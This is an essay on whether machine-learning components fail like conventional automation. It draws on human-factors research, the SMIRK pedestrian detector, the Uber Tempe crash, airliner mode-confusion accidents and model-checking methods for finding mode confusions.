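# Treating AI as ordinary automation: do machine-learning components fail in the ways automated systems already do?

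## What are automation and machine learning, and how do engineers describe failure?

Automation is the use of hardware and software to do a task that a person would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, a controller keeps a chemical reactor at the right temperature, and a car's braking system detects pedestrians. Engineers now build many such systems with machine learning, in which a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of examples. Some safety engineers and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) regard machine learning as a new way to build automation, and expect these systems to fail in ways familiar from decades of accidents. Others think that learned software violates assumptions that safety practice depends on.

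The definition depends on the function, regardless of the technology. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, defines automation in much the same way, as the "independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human used to do the work. By that standard, a neural network that spots pedestrians is automation, as is a thermostat, but the definition does not establish how the network fails.

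### One function, built two ways

Pedestrian detection is a useful example because engineers have done it with both hand-written rules and machine learning. *Shape-based Pedestrian Detection* (Broggi, Bertozzi and colleagues, 2000) describes a rule-based program that ran on an experimental self-driving car. The program searched each image for shapes with human size and proportions and strong symmetry about a vertical axis. It then refined its distance estimate with a second camera and checked each detection against the previous frame. In city tests it found fully visible pedestrians at 10 to 40 metres. If such a program misses someone carrying a ladder, an engineer can read the symmetry rule and see why. Programs like this are conventional software, which means their behaviour follows from instructions that people can read and, in a safety-critical product, trace to written requirements.

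Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built the function as a learned component, a part of a system that gets its behaviour from data. They produced images in a driving simulator, with the pedestrians marked, and trained a neural network on them without writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Training changes millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce a score that measures the network's mistakes on the examples (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025). The score rarely reaches zero, and even a zero would not guarantee correct results on new images.

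SMIRK, the resulting emergency-braking system, still has written requirements. The top one is that the car shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two parts, detecting pedestrians (the "if") and not braking for anything else (the "only if"), and then set numerical targets. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, the detector must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy out to 80 metres, and miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres.

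The trace stops there because no single parameter in the network corresponds to any of these sentences. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's main functional-safety standard, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Whether the training images can substitute for the missing specification is a separate dispute.

Real systems tend to mix the two methods. SMIRK also contains hand-written rules, including one that pedestrians do not fly, and a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. It has only run in a simulator, and its operating domain (the conditions it is designed for) is deliberately narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, no other traffic, and a maximum speed of 70 km/h. SMIRK is therefore good evidence of how engineers can write requirements for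 a learned component, but much weaker evidence of how such a component would perform on a street.

### The person left in charge

SMIRK leaves a driver at the wheel, and most automation also involves a person. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) used the term supervisory control for the human work of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes" that otherwise run automatically. The computer repeatedly reads the sensors and acts, while the person sets the starting conditions and occasionally intervenes. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

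*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong with this job. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that the designer may see the human operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, since nobody chose them to make a sensible job. They mostly consist of watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

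Taking over requires skill that fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, an expert may control the process like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy corrections. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but there is no time for that in an emergency. The operator also needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload in an emergency, when the process is already going wrong.

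Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. Even an alert operator cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if the company installed it because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

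So the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control each shift, or practice on simulators, though she noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping the plant is cheap and simple.

She ran no experiment of her own but combined earlier studies of vigilance and process control with examples from plants, so the strength of each effect in a given system still has to be measured. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, traced her influence through three decades of research and accident reports and judged the problems still unresolved. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that training and procedures, like automation, can enlarge the problems they are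 meant to solve. Her argument matters for learned systems because almost none of it depends on how the automation works inside.

Later researchers named particular ways that supervision fails. Mode confusion occurs when a user is wrong about what state a system is in, as when a driver thinks the car is still steering after the steering function has switched itself off. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less than its actual failure rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias means following a system's advice, or missing what it missed, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. Both complacency and bias fit what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, which is over-reliance on automation that can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Handover is the transfer of control from an automated system to a person. At level 3 of the car industry's scale of driving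 automation, the driver may stop paying attention to the road but must be ready to take over on request.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers give distinct meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

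Suppose a programmer enters the wrong braking force for wet roads. This is a fault, and it lies dormant through a dry summer. On the first wet day, the program computes a stopping distance that is too short, which is an error. If nothing corrects the figure, the car brakes late, which is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure because another part of the system catches them. A system can also fail without a programming mistake if it meets its specification fully but the specification describes its function badly.

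These words also apply to learned components, though imperfectly. Salay and colleagues found faults specific to machine learning, for instance in the training set or in the layout of the network. They saw nothing new in the failures, since the component gives a wrong output for some input, as most failing software does. The words fit less well when a competently trained network misses one pedestrian among thousands, because investigators may find nothing specific to call the fault. The word "adjudged" allows for such cases, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to repair.

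The late-braking car suffered a component failure, because one part did not do what it was supposed to. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, contrast this with system failure, in which parts that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. The requirements themselves may be wrong. Their examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the crash of Air France flight 447 and the banking collapse of 2008, which either were system failures from the start or began with a component fault and grew into one.

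We can construct such a case from SMIRK's hazard analysis. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can brake. They rated braking for a pedestrian who isn't there as barely controllable. But after months in which the car has always braked in time, a driver may look less carefully. If the detector then misses someone, while staying well within its 7% allowance for misses, and the driver doesn't brake either, every part has still met its requirements. The failure is in the assumption that the driver would brake, which is the kind of assumption Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt.

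### The ordinary safety process

Engineers of aircraft, railways and reactors try to prevent both kinds of failure through a series of steps. The details vary by industry, but Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general form. The first step is hazard analysis, where a hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of harm. Analysts ask what would happen if each output of the proposed system were late, wrong or missing. They then change the design to remove the hazard or, if they can't, to limit the damage. These changes bring new hazards. For example, a sprinkler system installed to protect against fire can itself fail.

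This produces the requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world, and an argument that meeting them would make it safe. In design, engineers specify how the system will behave and choose an architecture that stops a fault in one part from spreading and keeps the critical parts few and simple. In verification, they check that the specifications satisfy the requirements, that the code satisfies the specifications, and that any code not needed to meet the requirements is harmless. Testing can do only part of this work. Airliners must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can run tests for that long. The remaining confidence has to come from understanding how the design works.

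The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. "Safe enough" means that the risk, which combines the frequency and severity of harm, is below what society will tolerate. The National Academies note that this threshold depends on the setting, so the same aircraft may face a different one in military service. Monitoring continues after release. Investigators examine incidents, and the regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Engineers return to the requirements when a new hazard is discovered at any stage.

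Engineers usually use safety integrity levels to decide how much effort to put into the safety of each part of a system. The levels run from 1, the least critical, to 4. The National Academies suggest level 1 for traffic lights and level 4 for fly-by-wire flight controls. A higher level requires more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation. Carmakers use letters instead, from A up to D. They assign a letter to each hazard, and every safety requirement that addresses the hazard inherits that letter.

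Salay and colleagues give an example of what the letters change. For handling errors, the car standard highly recommends graceful degradation from level C upwards, meaning that a system loses some of its function and keeps the rest. At level D it adds independent parallel redundancy. Bainbridge, however, had warned against graceful degradation in automatic systems because a gradual decline is hard for a supervisor to notice. She wanted them to fail obviously.

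SMIRK's 7% cannot be compared directly with one failure in a billion hours, because the first is a rate per image and the second a rate per hour. The detector processes ten images a second, and a further requirement is that in 99% of runs of five images, it misses a pedestrian in at most one. How much the repeated images help depends on whether the misses are independent, and a network that fails to recognise somebody in one image may well fail again in the next.

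### Three claims

The view that AI is ordinary automation combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- The interaction claim is that people make the same kinds of error with learned systems as with other automation.
- The component claim is that learned components fail in much the same ways as conventional components.
- The practice claim is that existing safety methods, standards and regulators can cover learned components.

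Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a driver's complacency may depend on how often the car has been right and hardly at all on how it works. The interaction claim would then hold even if neural networks failed in unfamiliar ways. Salay and colleagues come close to accepting the component claim while rejecting part of the practice claim. They think existing failure analysis applies, but that the car standard wrongly assumes engineers can fully specify a component's behaviour.

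Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, consider machine learning too opaque for anyone to show that a learned component contains few faults. They would instead rely on an older technique, the guard, which is a separate mechanism that checks a component's output at run time and blocks or replaces unsafe output. Both engineering claims could be true and the interaction claim false if people treat a machine that converses with them differently from one that sounds an alarm.

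## Why expect learned components to fail like other automation?

The clearest argument for the interaction claim comes from aviation. Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, made it in a conference paper complaining about how his field talks about automation. William Kaliardos works for the FAA, though the paper gives his own views and not the agency's. He ran no experiment and relied on earlier research. The argument has four steps:

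1. Machine learning is one way to automate a function, and conventional programming is another.
2. Operators respond to what a system does and what it displays. How engineers built it mostly stays out of sight and makes no difference to the operator's task.
3. Operators' trust in a system, and their reliance on it, therefore depend largely on its performance and its interface.
4. So the known principles of human-automation interaction still apply when the system contains a learned component.

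The second step relies on a distinction the FAA already makes in its guidance on cockpit equipment, between a system's behaviour as the crew perceive it and its internal logic. Kaliardos calls the information a person needs to do the task "operationally relevant". Someone dictating a message to a phone, for example, cares about accuracy and speed, and usually doesn't know whether the speech recogniser uses machine learning.

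Kaliardos then offers a test based on a 2021 US National Academies report on human-AI teaming. The report advised that such teams would do better than people or machines alone only if people could understand and predict the system's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. Kaliardos reprints this advice with a blank before the word "system" and asks whether the missing word is "AI" or "automation". The advice holds with either word. He thinks writers should replace "automation" with "AI" only where AI raises a specific issue for the people using it.

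He finds one such issue, explainability, which is the ability to tell an operator how or why a system reached its output. A neural network has no written rules, so the operator may be unable to get a needed reason from it. He also assumes, in a parenthesis, that the algorithm does not change once in operation.

Other aviation researchers classify AI similarly. Smith, Roth and colleagues (2025) place AI and machine learning within "information automation" in *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which they wrote for the FAA. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, think AI in aviation can so far be seen as "just more automation" because the pilot or controller remains in command. That reason would no longer apply if the human stopped being in command, but Kaliardos's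 argument still would.

### A different thesis from "AI as normal technology"

This argument is easy to confuse with a better-known one from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such technologies can transform a society, but they reject treating AI as something like a separate species, as utopian and dystopian forecasts commonly do.

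*AI as Normal Technology* is about the whole economy and society. It covers how quickly AI's effects will arrive, how people and AI will divide the work, what to do about accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and what policy should follow. It recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's later pieces are similarly broad. In May 2025 they argued that artificial general intelligence is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. In July they asked whether AI could slow science down, and in September they published a guide to the original essay. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, predicts that people will misread the label "normal technology" and adds that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

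Either thesis could be true without the other. AI could transform the economy within a few years while driver-assistance systems keep failing the way autopilots do, or it could spread as slowly as electricity did and fail in ways no engineer has seen before. Advocates of both theses object to describing software as if it were a person. Kaliardos objects to calling software "an AI" or a team member, because nobody can certify a function such as "mutual trust" until someone specifies what the equipment has to do. The FAA already refuses to accept "situation awareness" as the only description of a cockpit display's purpose.

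### How far each step holds

The first step follows from the definition of automation. The substitution test shows less than it seems to, because the four recommendations are so general that they would also be true of a guide dog or a new colleague. They set goals, and one system may be much harder than another to bring up to the same goal. Other sentences fail the test. For example, "The manufacturer can list the conditions under which the system will act" is usually true of conventional automation but usually false of a trained network.

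This difference can affect operators through their training. MCAS was the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) lists the three conditions under which it pushed the aircraft's nose down: a high reading for the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the autopilot switched off, and the flaps fully retracted. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, the pilots lacked adequate training in how to turn it off, but Boeing could have printed the entire rule for when it activated on a card. A pedestrian detector has no rule short enough to print, so its users have to learn its weak spots from experience or test results. The second step therefore needs a qualification, because although operators may never see how engineers built a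 system, the method of building it limits what anyone can teach them about its behaviour.

The exception for explainability matters more in some jobs than in others. A driver with two seconds to react can't read an explanation from any system, but an air traffic controller weighing a recommendation may well want to know the reason for it. Giving advice like this is a large part of what learned systems do.

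The assumption that the component stays fixed is reasonable for many products, whose behaviour, like that of conventional software, changes only when the maker releases a new version. Boeing's revised MCAS now also requires that the two angle-of-attack sensors agree and that the system has not already activated during the same event, which a crew can learn in a minute. But when a company retrains a network, its own engineers may have to test it to find out what has changed. Some systems also keep learning in service, and Kaliardos's argument does not cover them. *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)* argues that techniques which "evolve over time" fundamentally alter the way people and machines interact.

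Even if all four steps hold, they support only the interaction claim. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, which describes the agency's work on machine learning, states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". That counts against the practice claim but does not affect his argument.

Kaliardos recommends relying on specific tests and demonstrations rather than general claims about what automation can do. By that standard, his own argument is a prediction that still needs to be tested on people using learned systems.

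### Endsley's five ironies

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, agrees that AI inherits the problems of automation but thinks it also adds to them. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she argues that automating behaviour in a new way does not remove the difficulties Bainbridge described. People still lose skills, face extra mental work at critical times, and lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. She then sets out five further ironies, each of which could be a new kind of problem or an old one made worse.

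The first irony is that AI is "still not that intelligent". It copes badly with situations unlike its training data, so people have to stay and cover the gaps. Some of the evidence is dated. Endsley described the ChatGPT of 2023 as a mimic that could only rephrase the information it had stored, and current models do much more. But the irony doesn't depend on this example, because any imperfect system leaves some tasks for people, which was Bainbridge's point about the operator's leftover duties. How much is left varies between systems and changes as the models improve.

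Her second irony is that people understand AI less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Operators rely on a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, to decide where to look and what to expect. Pilots already had trouble forming one for complicated autopilots, and researchers named the result "automation surprise". For operators, a neural network's opacity is mostly a larger version of this problem. Developers face a new kind of problem, because they could read an autopilot's code to explain its behaviour but can't do the same with a network's parameters. Systems that change their behaviour while people are still learning to use them are also a new problem.

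The third irony is that people compensate less well for an AI system's shortcomings as the AI becomes more capable. They normally deal with an unreliable system by watching it more closely when it is likely to struggle. This works only if they notice when they have lost track of events, and they are bad at noticing. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and objective measures of their awareness. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Endsley grants that all automation has this problem, but argues that it is worse with AI, partly because AI can operate in more circumstances and so leaves people uninvolved more often.

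The fourth irony is that greater intelligence makes a system's limitations and biases harder to find. Gaps in the training data can produce errors unknown to both developers and users. People then anchor on the system's recommendation and look for evidence to support it, which is ordinary automation bias. The hidden errors, however, are of a new kind, because they come from how the component learned and a reviewer can't trace them to a written rule.

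The fifth irony is that natural communication makes it harder to tell how far to trust an AI system. People judge information by its source, its age, how noisy it looks and whether anything conflicts with it, and a chatbot's fluent answer removes these cues. Endsley cites a test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives for 80 of 100 topics associated with known misinformation.

This is the best candidate for a new kind of problem on the human side. A faulty altimeter shows a wrong number, but it doesn't give a persuasive explanation for it. However, the novelty comes from conversation, so it doesn't extend to components like pedestrian detectors. Designers can also restore some of the missing cues, for instance by labelling an answer's sources, as Endsley recommends.

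To test properly whether learned components differ from conventional automation in kind or only in degree, an experimenter would have to give people two systems, one learned and one conventional, with the same task, display and error rate. Neither Kaliardos nor Endsley reports such a comparison.

### What counts as an automation failure?

Researchers also disagree about what "automation failure" means. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, reject both very narrow and very broad definitions. A narrow one counts only malfunctions of the automation itself, and so leaves out accidents in which the software did what its designers intended with bad data. A definition that takes in every human misconception about automation is too broad to explain how people perform. They propose a taxonomy, which van Paassen and colleagues summarise as three categories, with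 a fourth kept separate:

- Elementary automation failures, in which an isolated component fails.
- Systemic automation failures, in which equipment, logic or functions work badly together.
- Breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation.
- Human and organisational slips and misconceptions.

MCAS fits the systemic category. A sensor wrongly reported a high angle of attack, the other two conditions were also true, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, as designed. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person watching the same signal would have suspected the sensor, because the aircraft had been climbing normally.

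Critics mostly object to how the taxonomy assigns causes. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asks whether a systemic failure should be attributed to the automation or to the organisation that failed to test for it. When an operator doesn't understand a system, the failure may be classified as inadequate training, though a poor interface could have made the system hard to learn. Chiou worries that the labels will also affect who or what gets blamed. "Automation failure" points investigators to the technology and "human performance challenges" points them to the operator, but neither label helps much in holding an organisation accountable. She would allow several labels for the same event.

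Van Paassen and colleagues prefer to classify failures by mechanism, because the original categories describe visible symptoms. Their scheme covers errors in learned components. For example, they treat phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no reason, as a problem of coordination between driver and machine. The initial error is often in the sensors or in the machine-learning software that interprets camera images, but the driver has no quick way to override the braking. They add that operators care mainly about function and will see any loss of it as an automation failure. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) goes further, arguing that the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys the system's state, whether the automation has failed or performed as designed.

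Learned components make elementary failures hard to distinguish from systemic ones. When SMIRK's detector misses a pedestrian but stays within its permitted error rate, the failure could be elementary, because the detector malfunctioned, or systemic, because every part met its specification. The taxonomy covers the event either way, but this is weak evidence that learned components fail like conventional ones. The taxonomy's categories describe the role a failure plays in an accident, and failures of learned and conventional components can play the same role but have quite different causes.

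### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal liability, reconstructed the crash second by second. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, in which all the classifications after the first came from the lidar, a laser-ranging sensor:

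| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
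| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her changed repeatedly within a few seconds, although it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB describes only what the software did, so the idea that the classifier was a learned component is an inference from how companies usually build such systems. If the inference is right, the classification failure is the part of the crash that looks least like a conventional breakdown.

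Explicit rules in the conventional code made wrong labels much more dangerous. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. A woman walking steadily across the road could therefore appear stationary again. The software also treated any object labelled "other" as static, and it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk.

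The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another rule then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. After that second, the system sounded a warning and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its rules allowed emergency braking only when it could prevent the collision. Uber's design also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

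These conventional rules were partly a response to unreliable perception. Uber told the NTSB that it added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay then used up most of the time left for braking. In Uber's simulation, its September 2018 software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. By then Uber had changed both how the system combined sensor data and how it predicted paths, so we can't tell from the result which change was decisive.

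**Operator monitoring.** The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She last looked down about six seconds before impact, for about five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity, and it called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

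She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. That would be enough to explain complacency without machine learning, so the crash fits the interaction claim well. But she also broke a company rule against using a phone, and a single case can't show how much of her inattention came from trust in the car.

Uber's self-driving test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut each car's crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but the division rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed those of the operator in the crash. The division had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers had reason to expect that operators would use their phones.

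After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed a system to monitor the driver's attention, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and set up a separate safety department. Established safety practice already included all of these measures or something close to them. They would have addressed several causes of the crash, but because Uber hadn't used them beforehand, we can't tell from the crash whether they are sufficient for a learned system.

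Every category in Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy applies to some part of the crash, which supports Chiou's case for overlapping labels. Her worry about blame also applies. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

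## Do people lose track of what a learned system is doing?

The best-documented cases of people losing track of what automation is doing come from the airliners of the 1980s and 1990s, which had no learned components. These cases are a baseline for the interaction claim, which predicts that drivers will lose track in much the same ways when a car contains a neural network.

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from Sarter and Woods (1993), *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a collection of papers for NASA. A mode error is an action that would be correct in one mode but is wrong because the system is in another, such as typing to insert a word while a word processor is in overwrite mode. Mode awareness is a supervisor's ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something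 its operator did not expect.

Loss of mode awareness, mode error and automation surprise can occur separately. Pilots who don't notice that the autopilot has changed mode have lost mode awareness, but they make no mode error until they act as if it were still in the old mode. Pilots can also name the current mode correctly and still be surprised by the autopilot because they misunderstand what the mode does.

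Sarter and Woods thought the older concept of mode error was too narrow for aircraft because it came from simple devices that change mode only when the user does something. An autopilot also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or its speed drifts out of a safe range, so a pilot can get into trouble by doing nothing.

### What airline pilots knew about their automation

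Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a programmed route. They first asked 887 pilots at one airline to describe incidents in which the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. The replies included 38 reports about the logic of automatic descents, mostly from pilots who could not picture the path the computer had calculated. Another 28 described mode changes that nobody had commanded. Because pilots chose whether to reply, the reports show what kinds of surprises happen but not how often.

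The researchers then watched ten crews learn to fly the aircraft in a simulator. The crews picked up the routine procedures quickly, but in the later sessions they had the same kinds of difficulty the experienced pilots had reported.

Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers had planned events along the route to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Before takeoff, for example, they asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engines to takeoff thrust, so if a pilot only pulls the levers back, the levers will move forward again. The pilot has to disconnect the automatic throttle first. Sixteen pilots left this step out. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and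 didn't know what it was for.

Later in the flight, the experimenters removed the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. Seven pilots did not know any way to disengage the automatic approach mode, which they might have to do immediately to avoid a collision.

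Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target and forgot to switch on the mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experience didn't reliably make pilots aware of gaps in their knowledge. One comment after the flight was "I never knew that I did not know this."

The takeoff result rests on what pilots said they would do, and a few insisted they would have held the levers back by hand. Other research measured behaviour more directly. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered unexpected changes in the vertical mode. The display showed each change normally, yet 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path. Boeing researchers found that pilots miss 30 to 40% of mode changes, even though the display briefly draws a green box around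 each new mode.

Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, trace mode problems to three sources:

- The user misidentifies the current mode.
- The user misunderstands how the system behaves in the current mode.
- The user fails to predict what the next change of mode will bring.

In Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990 partly because the crew failed to predict what the autopilot would do. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, this also put the autopilot into a mode that idled the engines and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

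### One number with two meanings

In another A320 crash two years later, a pilot probably misidentified the mode. On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter flight approaching Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The A320's autopilot panel used the same knob and display window for two descent modes. In one mode the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in the other a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", with a label nearby showing which mode was active.

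The captain had worked out an angle of 3.3 degrees while briefing the approach, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, on a path of roughly 11 degrees, and struck the mountain about a minute after starting down. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) shows that the crew had evidence of the problem, because the vertical speed needle was at the end of its scale and had turned amber. But both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The captain noticed that the aircraft was speeding up and extended the airbrakes, which dealt with a symptom of the steep descent. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, because French rules didn't require one and Air Inter had not yet fitted it to its A320s.

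The investigators could not establish exactly how the wrong descent began, and left three explanations open. The captain may have forgotten to switch to the angle mode, or pressed the wrong button, and then entered 3.3 believing he had switched. He may have meant to stay in the vertical speed mode and dialled in the number he remembered from the briefing. Or the panel may have malfunctioned, which the commission considered "very improbable". Only the first explanation clearly involves a false belief about the mode, because the second is a slip that the captain could have made while knowing which mode he was in.

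The window's design made both errors easier to commit and harder to spot. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the commission concluded that the design of the controls could have contributed to the accident. Later A320s show the vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

### Searching for a disagreement

Investigators found the ambiguity after people had died. John Rushby, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the case for guards described above, proposed a way to look for such problems in a design. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002), an analyst describes the system as a state machine, which is a list of possible states with rules for moving between them. The analyst then writes a second state machine for what a user might plausibly believe, based on training manuals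 or advice from human-factors experts. A program called a model checker runs the two together through every possible sequence of events. If they ever disagree, it prints the sequence that led there.

A made-up cruise control can show how this works. Suppose that it keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and that it has two states, standby and active. Pressing "Set" makes it active, and touching the brake pedal returns it to standby. It also returns to standby, without any signal, when the car's speed drops below 30 km/h. The driver knows about the button and the pedal but not about the speed limit. The model checker starts with both machines in standby, tries each of the three events, and repeats this from every new combination it reaches. It finds a disagreement after two events:

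| Event | Cruise control | Driver's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Standby | Standby |
| Driver presses "Set" | Active | Active |
| Speed drops below 30 km/h | Standby | Active |

In slow traffic, this driver would wait for the car to brake by itself. A designer could prevent this by removing the hidden change or adding a chime. Adding a chime would give the driver's machine a new rule, that the sound means standby. The model checker can then reach only two combinations, both machines in standby or both active, so none of the three events can lead to a disagreement. This assumes that the driver always hears the chime and knows what it means.

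Rushby's own example came from a NASA simulator study. A captain told the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Near that altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode, which cancelled the instruction to stop at 5,000 feet. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This took the aircraft out of the levelling-off mode, and it climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," although the autopilot had been armed to stop at that altitude.

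The model checker found this sequence in about a quarter of a second. It then found a new disagreement in a repair that other researchers had suggested, and another after Rushby corrected that one. He could also model forgetful pilots by letting their belief flip at random and checking whether a panel light would correct it before they acted.

A team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins applied formal analysis to a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet. Rosenkrans reports that the team found the system had hidden modes and ignored some pilot inputs.

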